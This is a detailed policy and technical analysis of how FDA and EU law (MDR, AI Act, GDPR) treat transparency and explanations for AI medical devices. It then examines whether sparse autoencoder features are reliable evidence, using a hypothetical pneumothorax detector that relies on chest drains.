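The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers how manufacturers should develop, describe and maintain AI-enabled devices. It was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA had put finalizing it on the B-list, its second priority tier, in *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, then made it a top priority for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The final version may differ and will still be only a recommendation.

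The draft defines transparency more narrowly than the joint principles do. The FDA defines it as clearly communicating "contextually relevant performance and design information" in a form people can understand and act on, and does not mention logic. The agency acknowledges that many models are opaque and may depend on correlations with no plausible biological mechanism, which would make them shortcuts. Its main remedies are representative data, subgroup testing and better communication, rather than examination of the model's internals.

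The recommended labelling would tell a hospital a lot about the pneumothorax detector:

- the role of AI in the device, what goes into the model and what its output means
- where the training and test data came from, how many cases they contained and how experts established the correct answers
- performance with confidence intervals, including results for important subgroups such as patients with more or less severe disease
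- all known limitations, and instructions for any monitoring that users need to do themselves
- an explanation of any extra metrics or visualisations that add context to the output

Only the last item would apply directly to a feature display. The FDA recommends that manufacturers explain a visualisation if they include one, but it does not recommend that they add one.

The agency suggests, but does not require, presenting the information as a model card, a short standard summary of a model's purpose, performance and limits. The FDA cites research in which model cards increased users' trust and understanding, and reports that appropriate transparency information more than doubled people's willingness to use a device. Greater willingness can be harmful if the device is poor. For example, a radiologist who trusts the drain-reliant detector more, without knowing about the 60% figure, is more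 likely to miss untreated patients.

The FDA recommends that manufacturers use the public summary to name the class of model, such as a convolutional neural network, and describe its limitations, its data, the statistical confidence of its predictions and any plans for updates. They can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. A feature list might well count as confidential if it would help a competitor understand how the model works.

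The request for all known limitations can put companies that use interpretability research to investigate their models at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies sell detectors that rely equally on drains. One trains an autoencoder, finds the drain features, reruns its tests and learns that sensitivity without a drain is 60%, which it should then report in its labelling. The other doesn't investigate, so it has no known limitation to report. The first company's product is safer to use because clinicians can allow for the weakness, but it may look worse to a hospital comparing the two labels. If the FDA routinely asked for results split by treatment status, the second company would have to measure the weakness too.

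The FDA also warns that telling users about a significant clinical risk, including poor performance in a subpopulation, may not be enough to control it. A reviewer could therefore require the first company to retrain its detector or restrict the detector's intended use, even though the label discloses the problem.

### What manufacturers actually publish

Public summaries rarely mention explainability methods. *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (Salih, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) screened 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for keywords such as "interpretable", "bias" and "robustness", checked the hits by hand, and kept 519 for analysis. Only 18 of these (3.5%) disclosed any explainability method, usually a saliency map, a highlighted region or another generic visualisation. The yearly share never rose above 5.5%, and in 2023 it was zero.

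The 3.5% overstates how common explanations are in the public record because it excludes the 586 summaries that lacked relevant evidence. The figure is 1.6% of all 1,105 summaries. But the keyword search may have missed some devices. Many radiology products routinely highlight suspicious regions, and a manufacturer could easily describe that without using any of the keywords. Salih and colleagues checked some summaries without keyword matches, which should have limited the problem.

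Manufacturers reported on other matters more often, though not consistently. Of the 519 summaries, 57.6% had evidence of robustness, such as repeatability tests, and 25% had evidence about fairness. The share with fairness evidence rose from 12.8% in 2021 to 33.5% in 2025, while the share with usability evidence fell from 36.2% to 16.2%. That decline matters because feature displays would need their own usability evidence.

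Other audits found that public summaries often omit much more basic facts. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. Fewer than a fifth of their summaries gave complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people a test correctly clears), and 15.5% reported race or ethnicity. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which includes older devices, found that 95.5% of summaries had no demographic information about the study population and 91.3% had no assessment of bias. For many products, a hospital could not find an overall figure like the pneumothorax detector's 88% in the public summary, let alone a subgroup figure like the 60% for untreated patients.

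Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) argue in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* that gaps in manufacturers' device testing make oversight by clinicians necessary. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites some direct evidence of these gaps. In a review of 903 AI-enabled devices, 24% had not gone through a clinical performance study, and only 2% of the investigations were randomised trials.

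But a missing figure in a summary is weak evidence that nobody measured it. Manufacturers write the 510(k) summaries and can withhold commercial secrets, and the FDA reviews a much larger file. Salih and colleagues acknowledge that missing data may reflect incomplete reporting rather than a failure to comply. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* also acknowledges this, but adds that summaries should contain most of the data on safety and efficacy.

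The difference hardly matters to a radiologist, because an unpublished test doesn't help them read an X-ray. It matters more for judging what the FDA demands. The audits show that devices can reach the market without a public explanation of their outputs, but not how often reviewers privately ask a manufacturer what its model relies on.

Publishing more information may not help everyone. According to *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, participants in an FDA workshop doubted that the available information was detailed enough or delivered well enough to support informed decisions. Much of that information is written by or for manufacturers. In *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, Lui and Wang (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that a summary can be full of technical detail and still give readers little means of assessing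 fairness. A 510(k) summary with a table of several thousand features would be an extreme case.

### When the explanation is itself an output

If the manufacturer of the pneumothorax detector added a panel listing the main features behind each alert, the panel would fairly clearly be part of the device under existing FDA texts, although none of them mentions sparse features.

The FDA counts everything users see, hear or touch as part of the user interface. In the draft guidance, it lists heat maps among the elements a user might turn on or off, and asks manufacturers to describe how such elements could affect users' decisions. A feature panel appears on the same screen and serves much the same purpose as a heat map, so there is little reason to treat it differently.

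The panel might also create a new intended use. If it displays "pleural effusion, +0.4", most radiologists will take this to mean that the patient has fluid around the lung. In its guidance on decision support, the FDA classes software that identifies normal or abnormal structures in an image as software that analyses the image. If a manufacturer has clearance only for detecting pneumothorax, its explanation could therefore act as an unauthorised effusion detector. A major change in a device's intended use requires a new 510(k).

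The manufacturer could add a note that the names describe the model's calculation, not the patient. This might help its legal position, but it would also remove much of the reason for having the panel, because a radiologist who can't take "chest drain" to mean there is a chest drain will get little from seeing the name.

The binding rule on design validation would also apply to the panel. It requires manufacturers to show, through tests under real or simulated conditions, that a device meets users' needs and its intended uses. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality regulation has incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 in place of most of its own text, but the agency considers the requirements substantially similar.

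No settled test exists for a feature panel. A sensible validation would start by comparing the feature names with what radiologists see in the X-rays, including X-rays where the feature is weak. Engineers would then need to suppress features and check that the score changes by about the amount the panel shows. Even if both tests went well, the manufacturer would still have to observe radiologists using the detector with and without the panel, because an accurate panel could distract them or make them too trusting.

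The accuracy requirement is stricter than it looks, because a panel makes several statements at once. If it lists ten features, each name is correct for 95% of the X-rays on which it appears, and the errors are independent, then the chance that the whole panel is correct is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

About four panels in ten would contain at least one wrong name. Listing only the three largest contributions would raise the share of panels with no wrong names to 86%, but would hide more of the score. In practice, the errors might cluster in unusual X-rays, which would leave more panels entirely correct but put more wrong names in the rest.

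It is uncertain how much of this evidence the FDA would demand. The agency adjusts its requirements to the risk, so it might accept a modest usability study for an optional panel if the manufacturer makes no safety claims about it. It would have reason to ask for much more if the manufacturer presented the panel as a safeguard, for example against automation bias among radiologists, because the manufacturer's risk assessment would then depend on the panel working.

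A company that uses features only during development avoids most of these problems, because reviewers would judge the results of the tests the features prompted, and radiologists would not have to rely on the features' names.

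## What EU law requires manufacturers to disclose and explain

The MDR, which currently governs AI devices in the EU, does not require manufacturers to explain individual outputs. The AI Act comes closer to requiring explanations, but its rules for medical devices do not apply until August 2028, and the most important one has two defensible readings. Patients can sometimes demand an explanation under the AI Act or data protection law, but those rights cover few medical tools, and the hospital, not the manufacturer, has to provide the explanation.

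### The duties in the MDR

Annex I of the MDR lists the safety and performance requirements for every device, and its section 17 covers software. Manufacturers must design software to perform repeatably and reliably, follow the state of the art in developing and validating it, and specify the hardware and IT security it needs. These requirements concern results and engineering practice, so a manufacturer can meet them even if nobody understands how its detector works.

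The "state of the art" standard could change somewhat because it depends on what competent engineers do. If most developers used sparse features to search their models for shortcuts, which is still a long way off, a notified body could reasonably ask a manufacturer why it had not done so.

Section 23 requires the instructions for use to cover the device's purpose, its intended patients and users, its performance, and any remaining risks, warnings and limits on use, in language the intended user will readily understand. Once the manufacturer of the pneumothorax detector knew that sensitivity was 60% in patients without a drain, it would have to include that as a limitation. A radiologist who had read the instructions might still not know why a particular X-ray scored 0.91.

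The technical documentation, a confidential file for notified bodies and authorities, covers how the device works in more detail. Under Annex II, manufacturers must describe its "principles of operation" and "mode of action", with scientific proof if necessary. The same words apply to hip implants and wound dressings, and a software company can probably satisfy them by describing the network's design, training and validation, though someone could argue that a black box has no proven mode of action. A feature analysis would strengthen the file, but Annex II does not require one.

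Article 7 could count against a feature panel. It forbids manufacturers to mislead users about a device, for example by claiming functions it does not have or giving a false impression of a diagnosis. If a panel displays "pleural effusion, +0.4" but the feature really responds to the text that one hospital prints on its images, the manufacturer has a legal problem that it would not have had without the panel.

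### What manufacturers publish under the MDR

The MDR requires a manufacturer that has a website to post the device's safety and performance information there and keep it up to date. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined how much buyers can learn from the public documentation of 14 CE-marked radiology AI products, all in class IIb. The researchers searched the documentation for answers to 55 questions about development, validation, ethics and limits on use, giving one point for a full answer and half a point for a partial one.

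The median product scored 29.1%, or 16 points out of 55, and scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%. Manufacturers often left out information about training data and rarely included caveats about particular patient groups or clinical settings. A buyer would therefore have been unlikely to find anything like the pneumothorax detector's separate results for patients with and without drains.

Fourteen products is a small sample. Fehr and colleagues took their questions from guidelines on trustworthy AI, not from the MDR, so a low score does not prove that a manufacturer broke the law. But some of the gaps concern limitations on use, which section 23 covers. For these products, better enforcement of the existing disclosure rules might help hospitals more than a new duty to explain outputs.

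### Article 13 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. The MDCG (2025) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, a committee of member states that coordinates the Act, explain how these duties fit with the MDR in a joint FAQ, MDCG 2025-6. AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk because a notified body has to assess them. Most class I devices are not, and neither are devices that a hospital makes for its own use under the MDR's in-house exemption. A hospital that built its own pneumothorax detector could therefore avoid the high-risk duties.

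Under the Act, the provider puts a system on the market and the deployer uses it. For a medical device, these are normally the manufacturer and the hospital. Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately".

Article 13 also lists what the instructions for use must contain. Much of the list resembles the MDR's, including the intended purpose, the level of accuracy, known risks and, when appropriate, performance for specific groups of people. Two items go further than the MDR, both required only "where applicable": a description of the system's technical ability to provide information "relevant to explain its output", and information that enables deployers to interpret the output.

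On a broad reading, the provider must give some explanation of why the system produced an output. A hospital whose radiologists see a score of 0.91 and can't tell whether it reflects a lung edge or a plastic tube is arguably unable to interpret it. The MDCG leans strongly toward this reading. It describes transparency and explainability as "binding obligations" and expects manufacturers to ensure that deployers can understand the logic of a device's AI components, with the help of interpretation tools and suitable user interfaces.

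On a narrow reading, interpreting an output means knowing what it refers to, how reliable it is and what to do about it. For example, the manufacturer could state that seven in ten emergency patients who score above 0.9 have a pneumothorax, and that the figure is lower for patients with a drain. With this information, a radiologist could use the score appropriately without an explanation of how the network works internally.

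In *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act*, Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues (2023) argued that the Act neither requires explainable AI nor bans black boxes, but relies on documentation and human oversight. This is close to the narrow reading. They were writing about the draft Act, but the final wording does not clearly contradict them. "Where applicable" would be an odd choice if the Act required explanations from every system. The legislators also stated directly in Article 86 that they wanted people to receive explanations in the cases it covers.

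The narrow reading seems to fit the text better. The FAQ is not binding, does not represent the Commission's official position, and leaves the final interpretation of the law to the EU's Court of Justice. Its answers on transparency don't specify a method of explanation or a standard for a good explanation. A cautious manufacturer would still take it seriously, because the governments that endorsed it also supervise the notified bodies.

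On the broad reading, a faithful feature-level explanation could be one way to comply, but an unfaithful one would work against compliance by making outputs harder to interpret. On the narrow reading, a manufacturer could leave the explanation out. If the manufacturer included one, the "where applicable" condition would be met, and the instructions would have to describe what the explanation can do. It would be hard to do that honestly without stating how much it leaves unexplained and what share of the feature names had passed a test.

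The AI Act and the MDR also differ in who receives the information. The MDCG points out that a deployer under the AI Act is not the same as a user under the MDR, who is the person operating the device. Article 13 of the AI Act is aimed at the hospital, whose physicists and procurement staff could have time to study a general account of the features. Article 14 is more relevant to the radiologist with a patient waiting.

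### Standards that would settle the question

Manufacturers usually show that they comply with an EU law by following a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A standard on transparency could therefore determine in practice how much explanation is enough.

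JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, is writing the standards for the AI Act, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight, but the work is late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026, and its preamble gives the delay as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. Legislators also told the Commission to request standards that would let manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the law specific to their products together.

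Until those standards exist, a manufacturer must persuade its notified body case by case, whether its evidence of compliance is a feature panel or good instructions and subgroup results. Instructions and subgroup results are at least a familiar kind of evidence.

### Article 14 and the person in charge

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people a hospital assigns to this must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

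- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account "the interpretation tools and methods available"
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system

The word "available" causes the same problem here as in the FDA's transparency principles, because a provider that never trains an autoencoder can say it has no such tool. Article 14 mentions such tools only as an example of what to take into account, so it is hard to read it as requiring providers to create one.

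A feature panel could still help with several items on the list. A radiologist who sees that most of a score comes from drain features has a specific reason to override it, and one who sees the same pattern on forty X-rays in a week has noticed unexpected system behaviour. But neither case shows that a panel is necessary, because a provider could train staff to recognise automation bias and add an override button without explaining individual outputs. The panel might also make automation bias worse, which would undermine one of the other items on the list.

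The MDCG treats oversight as a form of risk control and ranks the measures in the same order as the MDR. Manufacturers should first remove risks through safe design, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on information for users. If the manufacturer of the pneumothorax detector discovers from the model's features that it relies on drains, the manufacturer should retrain the model if it can. Showing radiologists the drain's contribution in a feature panel and leaving them to correct for it would be a last resort.

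### Article 11 and the technical file

Article 11 requires a provider to prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV before selling the system. A medical device manufacturer can put this in the same file as its MDR documentation. Annex IV requires "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main design choices and their rationale, what the system optimises for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need in order to interpret the outputs.

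Feature analysis fits these requirements better than it fits any in Articles 13 or 14. For a detector with a linear head, an engineer can list the features that generally push the score up or down, and that list comes fairly close to describing the general logic. The readers would be specialists with time to question the feature names.

However, a provider could probably satisfy Annex IV without it. The provider could describe the "general logic" by saying that a convolutional network computes a score and the device raises an alert above a threshold. "Parameters" might mean the network's weights, its inputs or the settings that engineers choose, and requiring the features of a separate autoencoder would stretch the term. Small and mid-sized companies have even more flexibility, since the European Union's 2026 amendment lets them supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which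 notified bodies must accept.

Under Annex VII, notified bodies can ask for further evidence or tests. They can also obtain access to the trained model, but only with a reasoned request and after other reasonable means of checking have failed. The amended Act applies both powers to medical devices. With the model and a suitable set of X-rays, a notified body could train its own autoencoder instead of relying on the manufacturer's list. This would remove the worry that the manufacturer had selected the features that looked best. Few notified bodies are likely to have staff who could do this today.

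A notified body might not read the technical file for a particular product before it goes on sale. For devices in classes IIa and IIb, the MDR requires assessors to check only a representative sample of technical files, and according to the MDCG the same sampling applies to the AI Act's requirements. If the pneumothorax detector were in class IIb, it could therefore carry a CE mark before anyone outside the company had looked at an analysis of its features.

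### A patient's right under Article 86

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if they believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that a deployer makes on the basis of certain high-risk systems. The deployer must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in the decision-making procedure and of the decision's main elements.

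The right covers only the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, which sorts them by use. Medical devices are mostly high-risk through a different list, Annex I, so most diagnostic software falls outside Article 86. The health-related uses in Annex III are few:

- triage of patients in emergency care, and the dispatch of ambulances
- decisions by public authorities on whether someone qualifies for essential public services, including healthcare
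- risk assessment and pricing for health insurance

A program that assigns priorities to patients arriving in an emergency department clearly qualifies as an emergency triage system. The pneumothorax detector is harder to classify. Hospitals often use such software to move urgent X-rays to the top of the radiologist's queue, and American regulators call this triage. A patient whose collapsed lung went unnoticed for six hours because the detector gave the X-ray a low score might argue that the hospital was using an emergency triage system. The hospital could reply that the software sorted images and that triaging patients was left to nurses and doctors. Either argument could succeed, and the answer may depend on how the manufacturer worded the software's intended purpose.

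Feature-level explanations could help a hospital meet this duty but would rarely be enough. Suppose a triage program reads a nurse's notes and recommends low priority, and its strongest features are "normal pulse" and "chronic pain". A staff member could turn these into a sentence that the patient can understand and dispute, for example by saying that the pain was new. But the patient also needs to know what the nurse did with the recommendation, and the model has no information about that. Under a modest interpretation of the duty, it may be enough to tell the patient that the software suggested low priority and that the nurse agreed after checking the pulse and blood pressure.

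The right's start date is also unclear. The EU's amendment postponed the sections of the Act that classify systems as high-risk and set out most duties for them. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so it has arguably applied since 2 August 2026. But the right depends on the postponed classification, which takes effect for Annex III uses in December 2027, and a court might well treat that as the start date.

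### Automated decisions and case C-203/22

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a significant decision about them purely by automated means. They are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

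The Court held that the customer could demand a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data to reach the result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step of the calculation would meet this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

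A table of several thousand features would clearly fail this test. A short statement such as "without the signs of a chest drain, the software would not have raised an alert" comes much closer to what the Court had in mind. But the Court was thinking of changes to a person's data, such as a different income, while ablation changes a number inside the model. A hospital that presented the two as equivalent would overstate what it knew.

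The phrase "actually applied" also makes faithfulness legally relevant. If a feature list looks sensible but does not reflect what drove the score, it does not describe the principles the software applied. In that respect the ruling is stricter than the MDR's rules on instructions.

The ruling would rarely apply to the pneumothorax detector, because in most hospitals a radiologist would read the X-ray and make the diagnosis. It could apply where software decides alone. In 2022 the company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays on its own when it finds no abnormality. A patient sent home on such a report would have a good argument that software had made a decision that significantly affected them.

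A decision can count as automated even when a human signs off on it. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, also about credit scores, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else draws strongly on it. A hospital whose staff accepted nearly every triage score without looking further might be in a similar position. The more automation bias a department has, the easier it is for a patient to argue that the software made the decision.

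The GDPR places this duty on whoever controls the data processing, usually the hospital. The hospital can't explain a model it did not build, so it would have to get the information from the manufacturer, ideally through the purchase contract. These requests could create more demand for explanations than Article 13 does.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

The European Union's amendment changed the dates but left the wording of Articles 13 and 14 alone.

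| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws such as the MDR |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicate duties it will limit |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for Annex III uses, such as emergency triage |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for the MDR's notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
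| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in medical devices |

If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the rules start, it can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. According to Cooley, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. This deadline may apply to products sold to public hospitals.

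The grace period gives manufacturers a reason not to modify their products. Suppose the pneumothorax detector goes on sale in 2027 and its manufacturer finds the drain shortcut in 2029. Retraining the model would probably count as a significant change and make the product subject to all the high-risk duties. Adding a feature panel might count as well. The MDR would still require the manufacturer to address a known safety problem, but a warning in the instructions would be by far the cheapest way to do so.

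To limit duplicate duties, the Commission may relax specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including Article 13, if the MDR already protects people at least as well. On the narrow reading, Article 13 is mostly about good instructions, so the Commission could fairly conclude that section 23 of the MDR already requires much of the same. On the broad reading, Article 13 contains a duty to explain, which the MDR lacks, and the Commission could not remove that duty without lowering protection. Its decision in 2027 may therefore show which reading it prefers. The MDCG has complicated the matter by saying that the MDR also supports explainability, which makes the two laws look more alike than their texts suggest.

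### The proposal to take devices out of the high-risk rules

The AI Act's requirements could become irrelevant to most devices before 2028. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of the MDR, COM(2025) 1023, that would move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Most of the Act's requirements do not apply directly to products in Section B. Under the amended Article 2, only the classification rule, one article on real-world testing and the closing provisions would apply directly. Some rules on regulatory sandboxes would also apply if the MDR incorporated the high-risk requirements. Articles 11, 13 and 14 would no longer bind the manufacturer of the pneumothorax detector.

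According to Taylor Wessing, the European Parliament had already tried to make this move in the 2026 amendment, with support from industry groups including MedTech Europe, but it was dropped in the negotiations. The industry objects that manufacturers would have to satisfy two sets of rules on risk management, documentation and quality control, which overlap heavily but are not identical.

Parliament's health committee voted on the MDR reform on 3 December 2026. Its version largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband objected that exemptions from the AI Act, together with fewer independent checks, could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing products and so have an interest in strict rules, but the objection could still be right.

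Several member states supported a single framework for AI devices to avoid overlaps, according to the Council of the European Union's June 2026 progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices*. Some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to write AI requirements into device law. Health ministers have since agreed on a common position on the reform, as reported in Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*. Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate a final text.

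Those powers matter because a product can move to Section B without losing the requirements. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B and required the Commission to write the AI Act's main high-risk requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. If legislators did the same for medical devices, something like Article 13 could return as part of the MDR, perhaps in clearer language. If they allowed the Commission to act but did not require it to, devices might go for a long period without an AI-specific transparency rule.

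The case for the move is stronger for risk management and quality systems than for transparency. The MDR already has detailed rules on the first two, so repeating them achieves little. But the MDCG acknowledges that the MDR does not explicitly address the risks specific to AI, and opacity is one of them. Under the MDR alone, a manufacturer would have to tell hospitals how well its detector performs and where it is known to fail, but it could leave unexplained what the detector responds to in an X-ray unless a notified body asked.

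## Whether sparse features are faithful and stable enough to serve as evidence

A reviewer could assess a named feature as they would a blood test. A manufacturer that relies on a "chest drain" feature is claiming that the feature detects chest drains. The reviewer would want to know how often the feature is wrong, whether the model uses what it detects, whether a retrained version would give the same readings, and whether something simpler would work as well. Most of the evidence on these points comes from language models, and some of it may not apply to medical images.

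### How a good feature can often be wrong

Suppose the "chest drain" feature is active on 80% of X-rays that show a drain (its sensitivity) and inactive on 98% of those that don't (its specificity). In a hospital where 5% of patients have drains, 10,000 X-rays include 500 with a drain, and the feature is active on 400 of them. It is also active on 190 of the 9,500 without one. The chance that an active feature is right is therefore

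400 / (400 + 190) ≈ 0.68

A radiologist who looked for the drain each time would find none in about a third of cases. To be right 95% of the time at the same sensitivity, the feature would need a specificity of about 99.8%.

The result depends heavily on the patients. In the manufacturer's archive, where 80% of the pneumothorax cases show a drain, the same feature would be right more than 99% of the time on those cases. A manufacturer that checked the feature's name only against this archive would think the name was nearly perfect. An engineer could raise the threshold for counting the feature as active, which would remove some false readings but miss more drains.

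A false reading still affects the score. If the feature adds 2.2 to the score of a patient without a drain, the display accurately shows how the score was calculated but wrongly indicates that the patient has a drain.

### Does the name fit?

Researchers rarely report a feature's sensitivity and specificity. In the most common test, a language model gets the feature's name and sorts equal numbers of examples that do and don't activate the feature. Using equal numbers can hide many missed cases. For example, if a feature named "drain" is active on 2% of X-rays, and drains appear in 90% of those and 10% of the rest, the test gives an accuracy of 90%. But in 10,000 X-rays, 180 with drains activate the feature and 980 don't, which is a sensitivity of 16%.

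Renzulli and colleagues used a balanced test of this kind on chest X-rays, and their best feature scored 82%. When they shuffled the names among the features as a control, accuracy dropped, so the names described the features to some extent. But the test can't show how many cases each feature missed.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) directly tests how often a feature fails to activate on relevant text. A language model reads texts that activate the feature and writes ten similar ones. The feature's score is the share of these new texts that also activate it. Some features with clear meanings scored low.

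Other feature names are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public database of language model features. Neuronpedia described one feature as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that description never activated it because it responded to the programming language Dart. It described another as third-person singular verbs, but that feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

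*FADE* (2025) traces some bad feature names to the examples the naming model sees. If the true concept is missing from the dataset, the naming model has to find a pattern in unrelated texts. The same could happen to a chest-drain feature if a manufacturer named its features from outpatient X-rays, which rarely show chest drains.

*DECODE* (2026) points out that different language models often give the same feature contradictory names, with no correct answer to check them against. Medicine has an advantage because a radiologist can usually check whether an X-ray shows a drain.

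Even an accurate name may not identify a single feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) warns that one description can fit many features, even when each feature cleanly represents its own concept. Four of the 21 names that Renzulli and colleagues list begin with "Right-sided pleural effusion". A radiologist who saw two of these names on one panel would have little idea what the second added.

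### Features with systematic gaps

A feature can also miss a whole category of cases that its name covers. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that training encourages this problem, called feature absorption, when one concept implies another.

For example, every pigtail catheter (a thin drain with a curled end) in the chest is also a chest drain. An autoencoder could represent an X-ray of one with two features, "chest drain" and "pigtail", each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. If all feature directions have a length of 1 and these two are perpendicular, a single pigtail feature whose direction combines both could give the same reconstruction with a strength of √2, or about 1.4. Training favours the single feature because its sparsity penalty is smaller. The "chest drain" feature then stays inactive for every patient with a pigtail catheter.

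Chanin and colleagues proved this for a pair of concepts in which one implies the other. As absorption increases, the reconstruction stays perfect and the sparsity penalty falls. Training similarly favors absorption in autoencoders that limit the number of active features, because absorption leaves room for another feature to be active.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes the usual test for absorption. Researchers look for words that begin with S but don't activate the main "starts with S" feature, even though a simple classifier can identify the first letter from the full activation. They then check whether another feature represents the first letter instead.

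Nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on chest X-rays. It would be worth doing because the gaps could be concentrated in particular groups of patients. If one hospital used mainly pigtail catheters, the feature could fail there but work well everywhere else.

### Starting from expert labels

Instead of naming features after training, researchers can choose the names first and train features to match them. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) did this in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the shapes of its glands, from pattern 3 to pattern 5, the most serious. In each of 812 small tissue samples, three pathologists had outlined the gland shapes they saw. The researchers continued training an autoencoder until groups of its features predicted those outlines. After this training, 69 of its 2,048 features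 belonged to at least one of six named groups.

To locate a gland shape, they added up the strengths of all the features in its group. This should reduce the harm from absorption if the absorbing feature is in the same group. They tested each group on samples from pathologists whose outlines had not been used in training. AUC was about 0.90 or higher for four of the six shapes, 0.76 for poorly formed glands and 0.72 for comedonecrosis, which is dead tissue inside the tumour.

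Expert labels are less useful for identifying what a feature detects when the labelled findings often occur together. Comedonecrosis, the weakest group, tends to appear alongside cords and solid groups of tumour cells, and only one of its five features was more strongly associated with it than with the other shapes. A drain and a collapsed lung also tend to occur together, so a manufacturer would need X-rays that show each without the other to tell which one a feature detects.

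### Does the feature drive the output?

A correct name describes only what a feature detects. Researchers test whether the model uses the feature by removing it and checking whether the output changes.

Zafeiriou and colleagues ran one of the most careful tests of this kind on medical images. Their grading network reads only the autoencoder's features. They removed the named features for each pattern and counted how many areas of tissue the network still assigned to that pattern. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and active about as often.

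| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in areas assigned to the pattern | Range for the 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

The comparison with random sets makes this result convincing, because removing any large group of features might disrupt a network. The named features mattered much more than others that were just as active.

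But almost half of the pattern 4 results remained, so unnamed features must also have supported them. Putting the autoencoder inside the model keeps reconstruction error out of the result, but a pathologist who saw only the named features could still miss half the reasons for a pattern 4 result. Removing the pattern 3 features also raised the number of pattern 4 results by 52%, so the effects were not confined to one pattern.

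Fel and colleagues provide causal evidence about drains. They compared accuracy in four groups of patients, divided by whether they had a pneumothorax and whether they had a drain. The classifier that had learned the drain shortcut was right 33.3% of the time in its worst group, compared with 56.0% for one trained on balanced data. They then used the tube features to estimate which directions in the activations represented drains, and retrained the classifier to ignore those directions. Several of the retrained versions matched or exceeded 56.0%.

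This is good evidence that the tube features together captured what the classifier relied on. However, the test set had only 25 patients in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

These results are better than those from steering MAIRA-2, which rarely produced only the intended change. This may be partly because both teams worked with groups of features, and because their models made a narrow decision instead of writing a report.

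### Would a second training run find the same features?

An autoencoder starts from random weights, so training it twice on the same data can produce two different lists of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They paired each feature from one run with a feature from the other and compared their directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. A pair counted as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

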